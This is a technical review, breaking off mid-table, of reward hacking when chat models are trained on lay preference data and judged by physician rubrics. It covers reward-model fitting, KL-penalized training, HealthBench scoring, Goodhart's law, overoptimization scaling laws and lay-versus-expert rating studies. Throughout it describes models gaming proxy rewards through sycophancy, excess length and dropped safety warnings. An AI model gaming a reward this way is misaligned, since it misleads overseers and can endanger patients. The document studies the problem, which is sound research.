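# Reward hacking when a reward model learns generic preferences and experts judge the result

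## Reward models, generic preferences and expert criteria

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system trained to raise a score does so without improving the quality the score is meant to measure, or while making it worse. In chat models, the score often comes from a reward model, a second model that has learned from many comparisons which answers people tend to prefer. Training then shifts the language model, called the policy, towards answers that the reward model rates highly.

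The comparisons mostly come from ordinary users, paid crowd workers or a general-purpose AI model that stands in for them. These choices are generic preferences, meaning that they are made without specialist criteria. A physician reading a medical answer applies expert criteria, such as whether the dose is right or whether the patient should go straight to hospital. Medical AI often uses both standards. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *ProMedical* that medical benchmarks increasingly check fine-grained clinical reasoning, while training still relies mainly on coarse choices between two whole answers.

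Training optimizes a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality developers want. A proxy mismatch is any difference between what that score measures and the standard someone later uses to judge the result.

### Collecting preferences

Developers train many chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference data and train a reward model on it, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

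To produce the data, an annotator chats with the model, reads two candidate answers to the latest message and picks the better one. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, for instance on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, but only the direction of each choice was used for training. Consumer products collect similar judgments from their users. ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side, and Arena, a public website for comparing models, asks visitors to vote.

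The label only ranks one answer above another. Lambert points out that both may be wrong, and the reward model still learns to score the chosen one higher. In mathematics, developers can avoid this problem by marking as chosen whichever answer reaches the right result. Open-ended medical advice has no such answer key, so the label depends on what the annotator noticed and liked. Annotators are known to favour long answers and certain formatting. They also reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Lambert adds that the labelling criteria developers think to write down often don't cover leanings like sycophancy.

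Many developers now replace human annotators with a language model, which is far cheaper. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, whereas AI labels are consistent but quite biased. The rule needs a caveat in medicine, because a label can accurately record what a layperson prefers and still poorly predict what a physician would choose.

### Fitting the reward model

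Developers usually turn the choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and assumes that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing the strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by it, gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

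Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of winning the comparison. An answer that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has about a 95% chance. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it, and a reward of 2 is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

The reward model $r_\theta$ is normally a language model with one extra layer, which outputs a single number for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. For each pair with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, training lowers the loss

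$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is close to zero when the model scores the chosen answer much higher than the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected answer higher. Developers commonly train on the data only once to avoid overfitting.

The primer *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states that this procedure assumes each answer has one underlying score, with random noise accounting for the rest of the variation in annotators' choices. Under that assumption, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the observed choices. If one annotator in ten were a pharmacist who kept rejecting a popular but dangerous answer, the fitted model would therefore treat those votes as noise around the majority's score.

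A reward model's single score also has to combine qualities that may conflict. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) criticize medical reward models on this point in *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, because accuracy, safety, compliance with rules and empathy are separate qualities whose importance varies with the case. An emergency calls first for a judgment of urgency, while a chronic illness calls for complete advice on follow-up.

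### Training the policy

Once the reward model exists, developers adjust the policy $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. One can estimate the divergence by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. The penalty is large when the policy favours answers that the starting model would almost never write. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

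This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Ideal training would therefore multiply the starting probability of every answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Real training only approximates this, but the formula shows how much depends on small differences in reward when $\beta$ is low.

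Best-of-n selection is one of three other methods that recur in the experiments. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Researchers often use this method as a baseline because it optimizes for the reward model's score without training the policy further.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same prompt and calculates how many standard deviations each answer's reward is above or below the group's mean. Training then makes answers above the mean more likely and answers below it less likely. The reward can come from a reward model or any other scoring procedure.

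Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It widens the gap between their probabilities relative to the starting model. Its derivation uses the same Bradley–Terry assumption and KL-penalized objective, with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as an implicit reward, so the policy learns the annotators' standard just as directly.

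### Rubrics and HealthBench

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria against which someone checks an answer one by one. The checking usually falls to a language model, the grader, which returns a yes or no for each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

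Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Weights are positive for things a good answer contains and negative for things it avoids. Unlike a preference label, a rubric at least puts the standard in writing. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that the resulting score is still a proxy, since the policy learns to pass the rubric as the grader applies it.

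HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the most prominent medical benchmark of this kind. It contains 5,000 health conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese counterpart. The criteria test factual accuracy, suitable escalation and compliance with instructions, among other things, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, including penalties, divided by the total positive points available. The score is negative if the penalties outweigh the positive points the answer earns.

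Most criteria apply to only one conversation. Another 34, the consensus criteria, recur across conversations and cover general good practice, such as referring emergencies to urgent care, asking for missing context and hedging when the facts are uncertain. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to score 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews. About 85% of the 41,180 criteria it applied were specific to one conversation, and 15% were consensus criteria. About 30% of all the criteria described content to avoid.

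The grader is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The AI Overviews study kept HealthBench's grading prompt and settings, and had GPT-4.1 judge each criterion in a separate request. HealthBench also includes 60,896 physician verdicts for checking automated grading. They cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these cases. All the verdicts concern consensus criteria, so they can't be used to directly check grading on the conversation-specific criteria that make up most of a typical rubric.

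Other researchers object to the scoring itself. HealthBench adds up points, so several minor merits can make up for a serious omission, whereas *ClinConsensus* gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. Geng and colleagues worry that a model trained on summed scores could trade safety for usefulness. They rank answers by safety violations first and consider other merits only when two answers tie on safety. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes the weights, which people set by hand without a transparent rationale or a formal link to the hierarchy of medical evidence.

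### A constructed example

In a constructed example, a user has been taking acetaminophen (paracetamol) for a fever and asks about adding a combination cold medicine at bedtime. Answer A is warm and neatly laid out. It explains that night-time cold medicines can help with sleep, suggests rest and fluids, and tells the user to read the label and see a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days. Answer B says in three blunt sentences that many cold medicines already contain acetaminophen, so the doses add up, that too much can damage the liver, and that the user should read the label before taking anything else.

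Ten lay raters compare A and B, and seven prefer A. If the reward model scores A higher than B by $\Delta$, its average loss over the ten votes is $-0.7\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.3\log\sigma(-\Delta)$. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.7$, which gives $\Delta = \ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85.

A physician then writes a rubric. Its main item is based on a real one from Jin and colleagues, which requires an answer about a child's cold medicine to point out the overlapping acetaminophen and the risk to the liver.

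| Criterion | Points | A meets it | B meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that many cold medicines also contain acetaminophen | +5 | no | yes |
| Names liver damage as the danger of taking too much | +2 | no | yes |
| Tells the user to read the label | +1 | yes | yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | +2 | yes | no |
| Recommends more than the daily maximum | −6 | no | no |
| **Score out of 10** | | **3** | **8** |

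The HealthBench method gives A a score of 0.30 and B a score of 0.80. The formula of Mahmoud and colleagues also credits both answers for avoiding the penalty, which raises their scores to 0.56 and 0.88. (All weights were positive in their own experiments, so there were no penalties to avoid.) Both methods rank B above A, the reverse of the lay raters' order.

Now suppose that the starting model writes A and B equally often, and that developers train it against the lay reward model. By the exact solution above, training multiplies the odds of A over B by $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$. Setting B's reward to zero gives these results:

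| KL penalty | Share of A | KL divergence | Mean reward | Mean rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0 | 0.42 | 5.5 |
| β = 1 | 70% | 0.08 | 0.59 | 4.5 |
| β = 0.5 | 84% | 0.26 | 0.72 | 3.8 |
| β = 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.69 | 0.85 | 3.0 |

Three raters in ten preferred the safer answer. With a weak penalty, the trained model almost never writes it.

### Three sources of error

The reward model in the example predicts exactly the 70% of raters who choose A. The error comes entirely from the labels, because the raters apply a different standard from the physician's. Adding labels from ten thousand lay raters with the same tastes would not correct this error. It would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.85 gap.

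Actual reward models also learn their labels imperfectly. Lambert distinguishes approximation error, where the model cannot represent the preferences, from estimation error, where it overfits the sample it has. Suppose the reward model had learned from other conversations that raters usually prefer neat formatting, and therefore scored A 2 points higher. It would then predict that 88% of raters choose A, and would be wrong about laypeople as well as about medicine. Lambert also mentions a more extreme case, in which repeating certain rare tokens raises the score because of quirks in the reward model's training. Better data or a better model can reduce this kind of error without any change in annotators' preferences.

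The final evaluation also measures the expert standard imperfectly. Mahmoud and colleagues separate mistakes by the grader from gaps in the rubric. In the example, a careless grader might count "read the label" as a warning about acetaminophen and give A the five points, which would tie it with B. If the rubric has a gap, such as no criterion that covers a false statement about some other drug, even a flawless grader would overlook the error.

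A reward model and a medical rubric may rank two answers differently because the annotators valued different things than the physicians did, because the reward model learned the annotators' preferences incorrectly, or because the rubric score is wrong. Telling these causes apart takes further evidence, such as a direct comparison of lay and expert ratings of the same answers.

### From mismatch to reward hacking

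Proxy mismatch exists before anyone trains a policy. In the example, it was fully present once the ten raters and the physician had given their verdicts, when the starting model still wrote the safer answer half the time. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the mismatched proxy moves the policy towards answers that earn a high proxy reward but not a high score from the expert. Over-optimization is the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises while real quality falls.

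Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They show that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Practically every useful proxy is therefore hackable, so the definition is a poor tool for telling good proxies from bad ones.

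*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore ties the definition to the starting model. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the starting model's behaviour. Hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. Every row for a trained model in the second table meets the second condition, with a rubric score below 5.5. The positive correlation is missing, however, because lay people and experts rank this one pair of answers in opposite order. If every medical question were like this one, generic preferences would be the wrong target rather than a proxy for medical quality. They are a proxy only if, across a model's answers in general, physicians tend to give higher ratings to the ones that people like.

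## Why optimizing a mismatched reward can lower expert-judged quality

Suppose physicians tend to prefer the answers that ordinary people like, but only weakly. For a model's answers to a given question, the proxy reward and the expert score are jointly normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.3. The model writes 100 answers independently, and the user receives the one with the highest proxy reward. On average, that reward is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The expected expert score is the proxy reward times the correlation, so the chosen answer's expert score is on average only about 0.75 standard deviations above the mean.

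A physician choosing from the same 100 answers would have gained the full 2.5, so choosing by the proxy achieves 30% of the possible improvement. A wider search increases that improvement. With 10,000 answers, the winner averages about 3.85 on the proxy and 1.16 on the expert score. Imperfect correlation alone therefore makes the improvement smaller but never causes a decline.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat this as the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent normal noise, the expected true reward rises linearly with the proxy. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the result to normal errors that depend on the true goal. As long as the goal varies more than the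 error, selecting for ever higher proxy scores raises the goal without limit, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected answers shrinks to zero. A weak correlation among top-scoring answers therefore doesn't prove that optimization does harm.

### The condition for a decline

The exact solution of the training objective, which weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ for a proxy reward of $r$, shows when quality turns down. Write $\lambda = 1/\beta$ for the strength of optimization, $q$ for the expert-judged quality of an answer, and $\mathbb{E}_0$ for an average over the starting model's answers. The trained policy's mean quality is

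$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda[q] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_0[q\,e^{\lambda r}]}{\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\lambda r}]}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[q] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda[q r] - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[q]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(q, r).$$

Quality rises as long as better answers tend to earn higher proxy rewards among the policy's current answers. It peaks when the covariance between quality and proxy reward reaches zero. In the opening example, training shifts both averages but leaves the covariance at 0.3, so quality never peaks. In general, a positive correlation in the starting model guarantees only that the first small step of training improves quality.

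Laidlaw and colleagues observed the correlation break down in a simulation where a controller gave insulin to patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward reflected the patients' health, while the proxy prioritized reducing the cost of insulin. The two correlated positively under the starting policy, but training on the proxy without keeping the controller near that policy cut the true reward from −72.6 thousand to −599.0 thousand. In a chat experiment, where a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward, unconstrained training lowered it from 16.4 to 9.2, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.8. They selected that penalty from several by comparing the true rewards, which a developer without expert ratings could not do.

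They also prove a guarantee. If the correlation under the starting policy is $\rho$, then, with each gain measured in standard deviations,

$$\text{true gain} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence measures distance from the starting policy and penalizes very unusual answers more heavily than KL does. The proxy gain cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. At a correlation of 0.3, the formula therefore guarantees an improvement only for a policy that achieves more than 95% of the largest proxy gain possible at its $\chi^2$ divergence. Other policies may still improve, but the formula does not guarantee it.

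*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways quality can change as optimization increases: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the outset. Under best-of-n selection, quality can change direction more than once, contrary to the paper's theorem that it has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. Suppose the only good answers are those between the 50th and 70th percentiles of proxy reward and those in the top 0.1%. The chance of receiving a good answer rises from 20% with one draw to 24% with the best of two, falls to 4% with the best of ten, and rises to 63% with the best of 1,000.

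Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a policy's distance from the starting model doesn't determine whether training does harm. A small change can do harm if it exploits a flaw in the proxy reward, and a large change can be harmless if the proxy is accurate for the behavior being changed.

### Trade-offs between features

One common reason the covariance changes sign is that an answer has limited room. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several valuable attributes and a constraint that prevents all of them from being high at once. The proxy counts only some of the attributes. In their worked example, a recommender system has four attributes whose squares can sum to at most 100.

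The same arithmetic works for a medical answer with two attributes, detail and clarity, whose squares add up to 100. Suppose the physician values the sum of detail and clarity, while lay raters reward only detail.

| Detail (the proxy) | Clarity | Quality (the sum) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 5.0 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The starting answer has too little detail, so adding some at first reduces clarity only slightly, and the physician approves. Past the midpoint, each further gain in detail is worth less than the clarity it removes, and the final answer is worse than the original. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Their result applies only when the attributes conflict. A rambling answer can become both more detailed and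 clearer, and the trade-off begins only when neither can improve without reducing the other.

Researchers have more evidence about length than about any other feature. Gao and colleagues report that optimized policies in some of their other experiments wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable. They suggest that a reward model may be trained only on cases where longer answers are better, and then favour length where it doesn't help. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), part of the association between length and reward reflects real content, though the reward levels off beyond roughly 100 tokens. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy solutions to school mathematics problems, while current ones can overcorrect and penalize them. Rubrics also encourage length, because longer answers meet more of the criteria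 that ask for content. Mahmoud and colleagues saw answers grow from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, and each added claim could be wrong.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Quality can also stall or fall because a few answers receive scores far above their true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the error. It examines how much the outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. A tail is heavy if it thins out more slowly than any exponential function. The normal distribution has a light tail.

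A light-tailed error $X$ is harmless if it is independent of the true value $V$. The training weight then splits into two factors, $e^{\lambda U} = e^{\lambda V} e^{\lambda X}$, and the second cancels out of the average of $V$. At a given $\beta$, the policy therefore reaches exactly the same average $V$ as if it had been trained on $V$ itself, but with a larger KL divergence because it also optimizes for the error.

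The cancellation requires the average of $e^{\lambda X}$ to be finite, but it is infinite when the error $X$ has a heavy right tail. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers raises its mean reward by at least 1 and its KL divergence by only about 0.013 nats (units based on natural logarithms). With errors above a million, the same gain requires about 0.00003 nats. If the errors were standard normal, producing values above 10 in a tenth of all answers would also add about 1 to the mean reward, but would require about 5 nats.

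Kwa and colleagues show that when the proxy reward's error is heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the starting model, but no more true value than that model. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart" and note that whether training finds such a policy depends on how the training proceeds.

A policy that writes ordinary answers 999 times in 1,000 and nonsense once is about as good as the starting model, so an expert would see no improvement, but no collapse either. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form by making the heavy-tailed error depend on the goal, so that the largest errors fall on the worst outcomes.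 Selecting for the proxy then drives the goal to its minimum. In that example, a somewhat lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, so tail thickness is a poor guide to harm when error and quality are linked.

Reward models may not have heavy tails in practice. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, and found a roughly normal distribution. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the mean reward by only about 0.02. These tests cover two small models and measure the tail of the reward, which is indirect evidence about the error. However, Gao and colleagues had already seen quality decline under optimization, which light-tailed errors cannot cause if they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues therefore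 favor the explanation that error and quality are dependent, and that answers that earn undeserved reward also tend to be bad.

### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate what such a dependence does when the proxy misranks a particular range of answers. They assume that the proxy reward is a function of the true reward, $r = f(q)$. A perfect proxy has $f(q) = q$. Let $R$ be the true reward of an answer drawn from the starting model. Substituting $f(R)$ for the proxy reward in the earlier formula for mean quality gives

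$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[q] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,e^{f(R)/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{f(R)/\beta}\big]}.$$

They then assume that $R$ is uniform between 0 and 1, which makes quality a percentile. An answer with $q = 0.8$ is better than 80% of the starting model's answers to the same prompt. The starting model's mean quality is therefore 0.50, and a trained model's mean quality equals its chance of beating the starting model in a head-to-head comparison. They also assume that $U = f(R)$ is uniform, so the proxy may rank the answers differently, but its scores have the same distribution.

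Under ideal training, the KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[U e^{U/\beta}]}{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[e^{U/\beta}]} - \log \mathbb{E}[e^{U/\beta}].$$

Only $U$ appears here, and $U$ is uniform whatever $f$ is. The two averages are

$$\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int_0^1 u\,e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\,e^{1/\beta} - \beta^2(e^{1/\beta}-1).$$

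Dividing the second by the first gives the mean proxy reward after training, $\bar{u} = 1/(1-e^{-1/\beta}) - \beta$. The formula for the divergence then becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\bar{u}}{\beta} - \log\big(\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)\big).$$

A perfect proxy and a badly wrong one thus move the policy equally far and produce the same rise in reward, so a developer who watches only those two numbers cannot tell which proxy they have.

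True quality does depend on $f$. Replacing $R$ with $f^{-1}(U)$, the true reward of the answer whose proxy reward is $U$, gives the central result:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[q] = \int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du, \qquad \text{where } w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}.$$

This is a weighted average of true quality over the proxy's ranking, with weights that grow exponentially towards the top. At $\beta = 0.2$, the top tenth of answers by proxy reward gets 40% of the weight and the bottom half gets 8%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the shares are 63% and 0.7%. Misranking poor answers soon stops mattering because the trained policy rarely writes them.

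### A proxy that reverses the top half

Take a proxy that ranks the worse half of the answers correctly and the better half in reverse. Then $f(q) = q$ up to 0.5 and $f(q) = 1.5 - q$ above it. The inverse has the same form, and the integral works out as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[q] = \frac{(0.5+\beta)\,e^{1/\beta} - (0.5+2\beta)\,e^{1/(2\beta)} + \beta}{e^{1/\beta}-1}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, this is $(0.6 \times 22{,}026 - 0.7 \times 148.4 + 0.1)/22{,}025$, or about 0.595. The last column of the table is for a proxy with the opposite defect, which ranks the top half correctly and reverses the bottom half.

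| KL penalty | KL divergence | Mean proxy reward | True quality, top half reversed | True quality, bottom half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| β = 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| β = 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

With the top half reversed, quality peaks at about 0.63 near β = 0.2. Over-optimization begins beyond that point, where the proxy reward keeps rising but quality falls.

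In the starting model, both defective proxies have a correlation of 0.75 with true quality, so a validation test that measured only this correlation would not distinguish them. Yet optimizing one leads to almost perfect answers, while optimizing the other brings almost no gain. In the long run, the weakly correlated proxy from the opening example, at 0.3, would work better than the reversed one at 0.75.

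Optimizing the reversed proxy never lowers quality below its starting level, so it doesn't count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. As $\beta$ approaches zero, quality approaches the true quality of the answer the proxy ranks first, which here is a median answer. If the proxy reversed the top 70% instead, its top-ranked answer would be at the 30th percentile, and quality would fall towards 0.30. That proxy has a correlation of 0.31 with true quality in the starting model, almost the same as in the opening example.

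Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward model should focus on distinguishing excellent answers from good ones. In their calculations, a proxy that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly comes close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence. They then test the idea by training models on medical questions. Khalaf and colleagues checked the mechanism by generating 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt and reversing the rewards of only the highest-scoring ones. The true reward under best-of-n selection eventually fell. Because they introduced the reversal themselves, the experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how often real reward models make this error.

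### Where the assumptions fail

The most restrictive assumption is that the proxy reward depends only on the true reward, so two answers of equal medical quality must receive equal proxy rewards. This will usually be false, because lay people and physicians judge answers by different features. For example, if two answers give the same correct advice, one warmly and one curtly, lay raters will prefer the warm one.

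Much of the result survives if one replaces $f^{-1}(u)$ with $m(u)$, the average true quality of all the answers whose proxy reward is $u$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[q] = \int_0^1 w(u)\,m(u)\,du.$$

The exponential weight remains, but the effect on quality now depends on the averages $m(u)$. If raters rewarded only warmth, and warmth were unrelated to correctness, $m(u)$ would be 0.5 everywhere and training would leave quality unchanged. If the warmest answers instead tended to omit warnings, $m(u)$ would fall for those answers and quality would eventually decline.

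This also changes which answers a developer should check. When the proxy is a one-to-one function of true reward, the answers it ranks first and the ones experts consider best can be the same group in a different order. When the proxy depends on different features than true reward does, the two groups may hardly overlap. An excellent but curt answer that the reward model ranks low is a missed opportunity, but the damage comes from answers it ranks high, so those are the ones to show to physicians.

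The uniform scale also has drawbacks. Measured in percentiles, an answer that recommends a lethal dose may be only one rank below an unhelpful one, so average quality on this scale can improve while rare, severe errors increase. The scale also caps the proxy reward, which rules out heavy tails. Real training exponentiates the raw scores, so if a reward model scores a few answers far above the rest, they get much more weight than their ranks would suggest.

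### The scaling curves of Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, ran their experiment on over-optimization before any of this theory existed except the trade-off model. They wanted to track quality throughout optimization, which would have required a prohibitive number of human judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers used 90% of the pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

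They plotted the gold score against $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. For best-of-n selection, they calculated the divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which comes to 3.6 nats for $n = 100$. Two simple curves fit the results, here with $a$ and $b$ for the fitted constants:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

In both curves, $a$ governs the initial gain and $b$ the later decline, but their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to zero, the starting model's level, at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed its prediction for $n$ up to 60,000.

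Larger proxy models had smaller values of $b$, and more preference data raised gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. The KL penalty had no measurable benefit beyond stopping the policy earlier on the same curve, though the researchers warn that this result could depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for a similar effect, so comparing methods by their divergence is misleading, although it is useful for tracking a single method.

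Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to the proxy's failures on answers unlike those in its training data. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would only have flattened the rise, as in the opening example.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in quality with DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. It fitted the reinforcement learning curve to these results, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall. Correcting for length did not remove the decline.

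Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far more preference data can help. In their model the true rewards of answers are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that has learned from $M$ comparisons and may move by at most $K$ nats cannot gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Allowing more divergence is pointless once $K$ passes the logarithm of the amount of data. With $p = 1$, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling set by the data by only 37%. They tested this range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and the highest gold score followed the predicted square root of $\log M$ closely. A plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992 for their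 smallest proxy).

All these experiments use a language model as the standard of quality. In Gao's and Aouad's experiments, the gold model that scores the policy also labels the proxy's training data, so the gold score falls only because the proxy learns those labels imperfectly. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their setup is that it omits another source of over-optimization, the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

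For a medical chatbot trained on generic preferences, the gold model corresponds to the lay raters, and nothing in the experiment corresponds to the physician. Better reward models and more lay labels would delay the decline in lay approval, but the curves don't show where expert-judged quality would peak. Expert-judged quality could start to fall well before lay approval does if physicians object most to the answers lay people like best, or keep rising for longer if they object mainly to answers that were already unpopular.

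## How lay people and experts rate the same answers

The direct way to measure how far generic preferences depart from expert criteria is to have lay people and experts rate the same answers. Few studies have done this, and most of them asked the two groups different questions. For example, physicians scored accuracy while patients scored trust. A gap between such ratings can come from the questions, from what each group knows, or from noise in a small panel.

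### Ratings of medical answers

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate the same 90 answers. They took 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions, and asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 for a concise reply to each. Every rater scored every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it, and saw the three replies to each question in random order.

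| Mean rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
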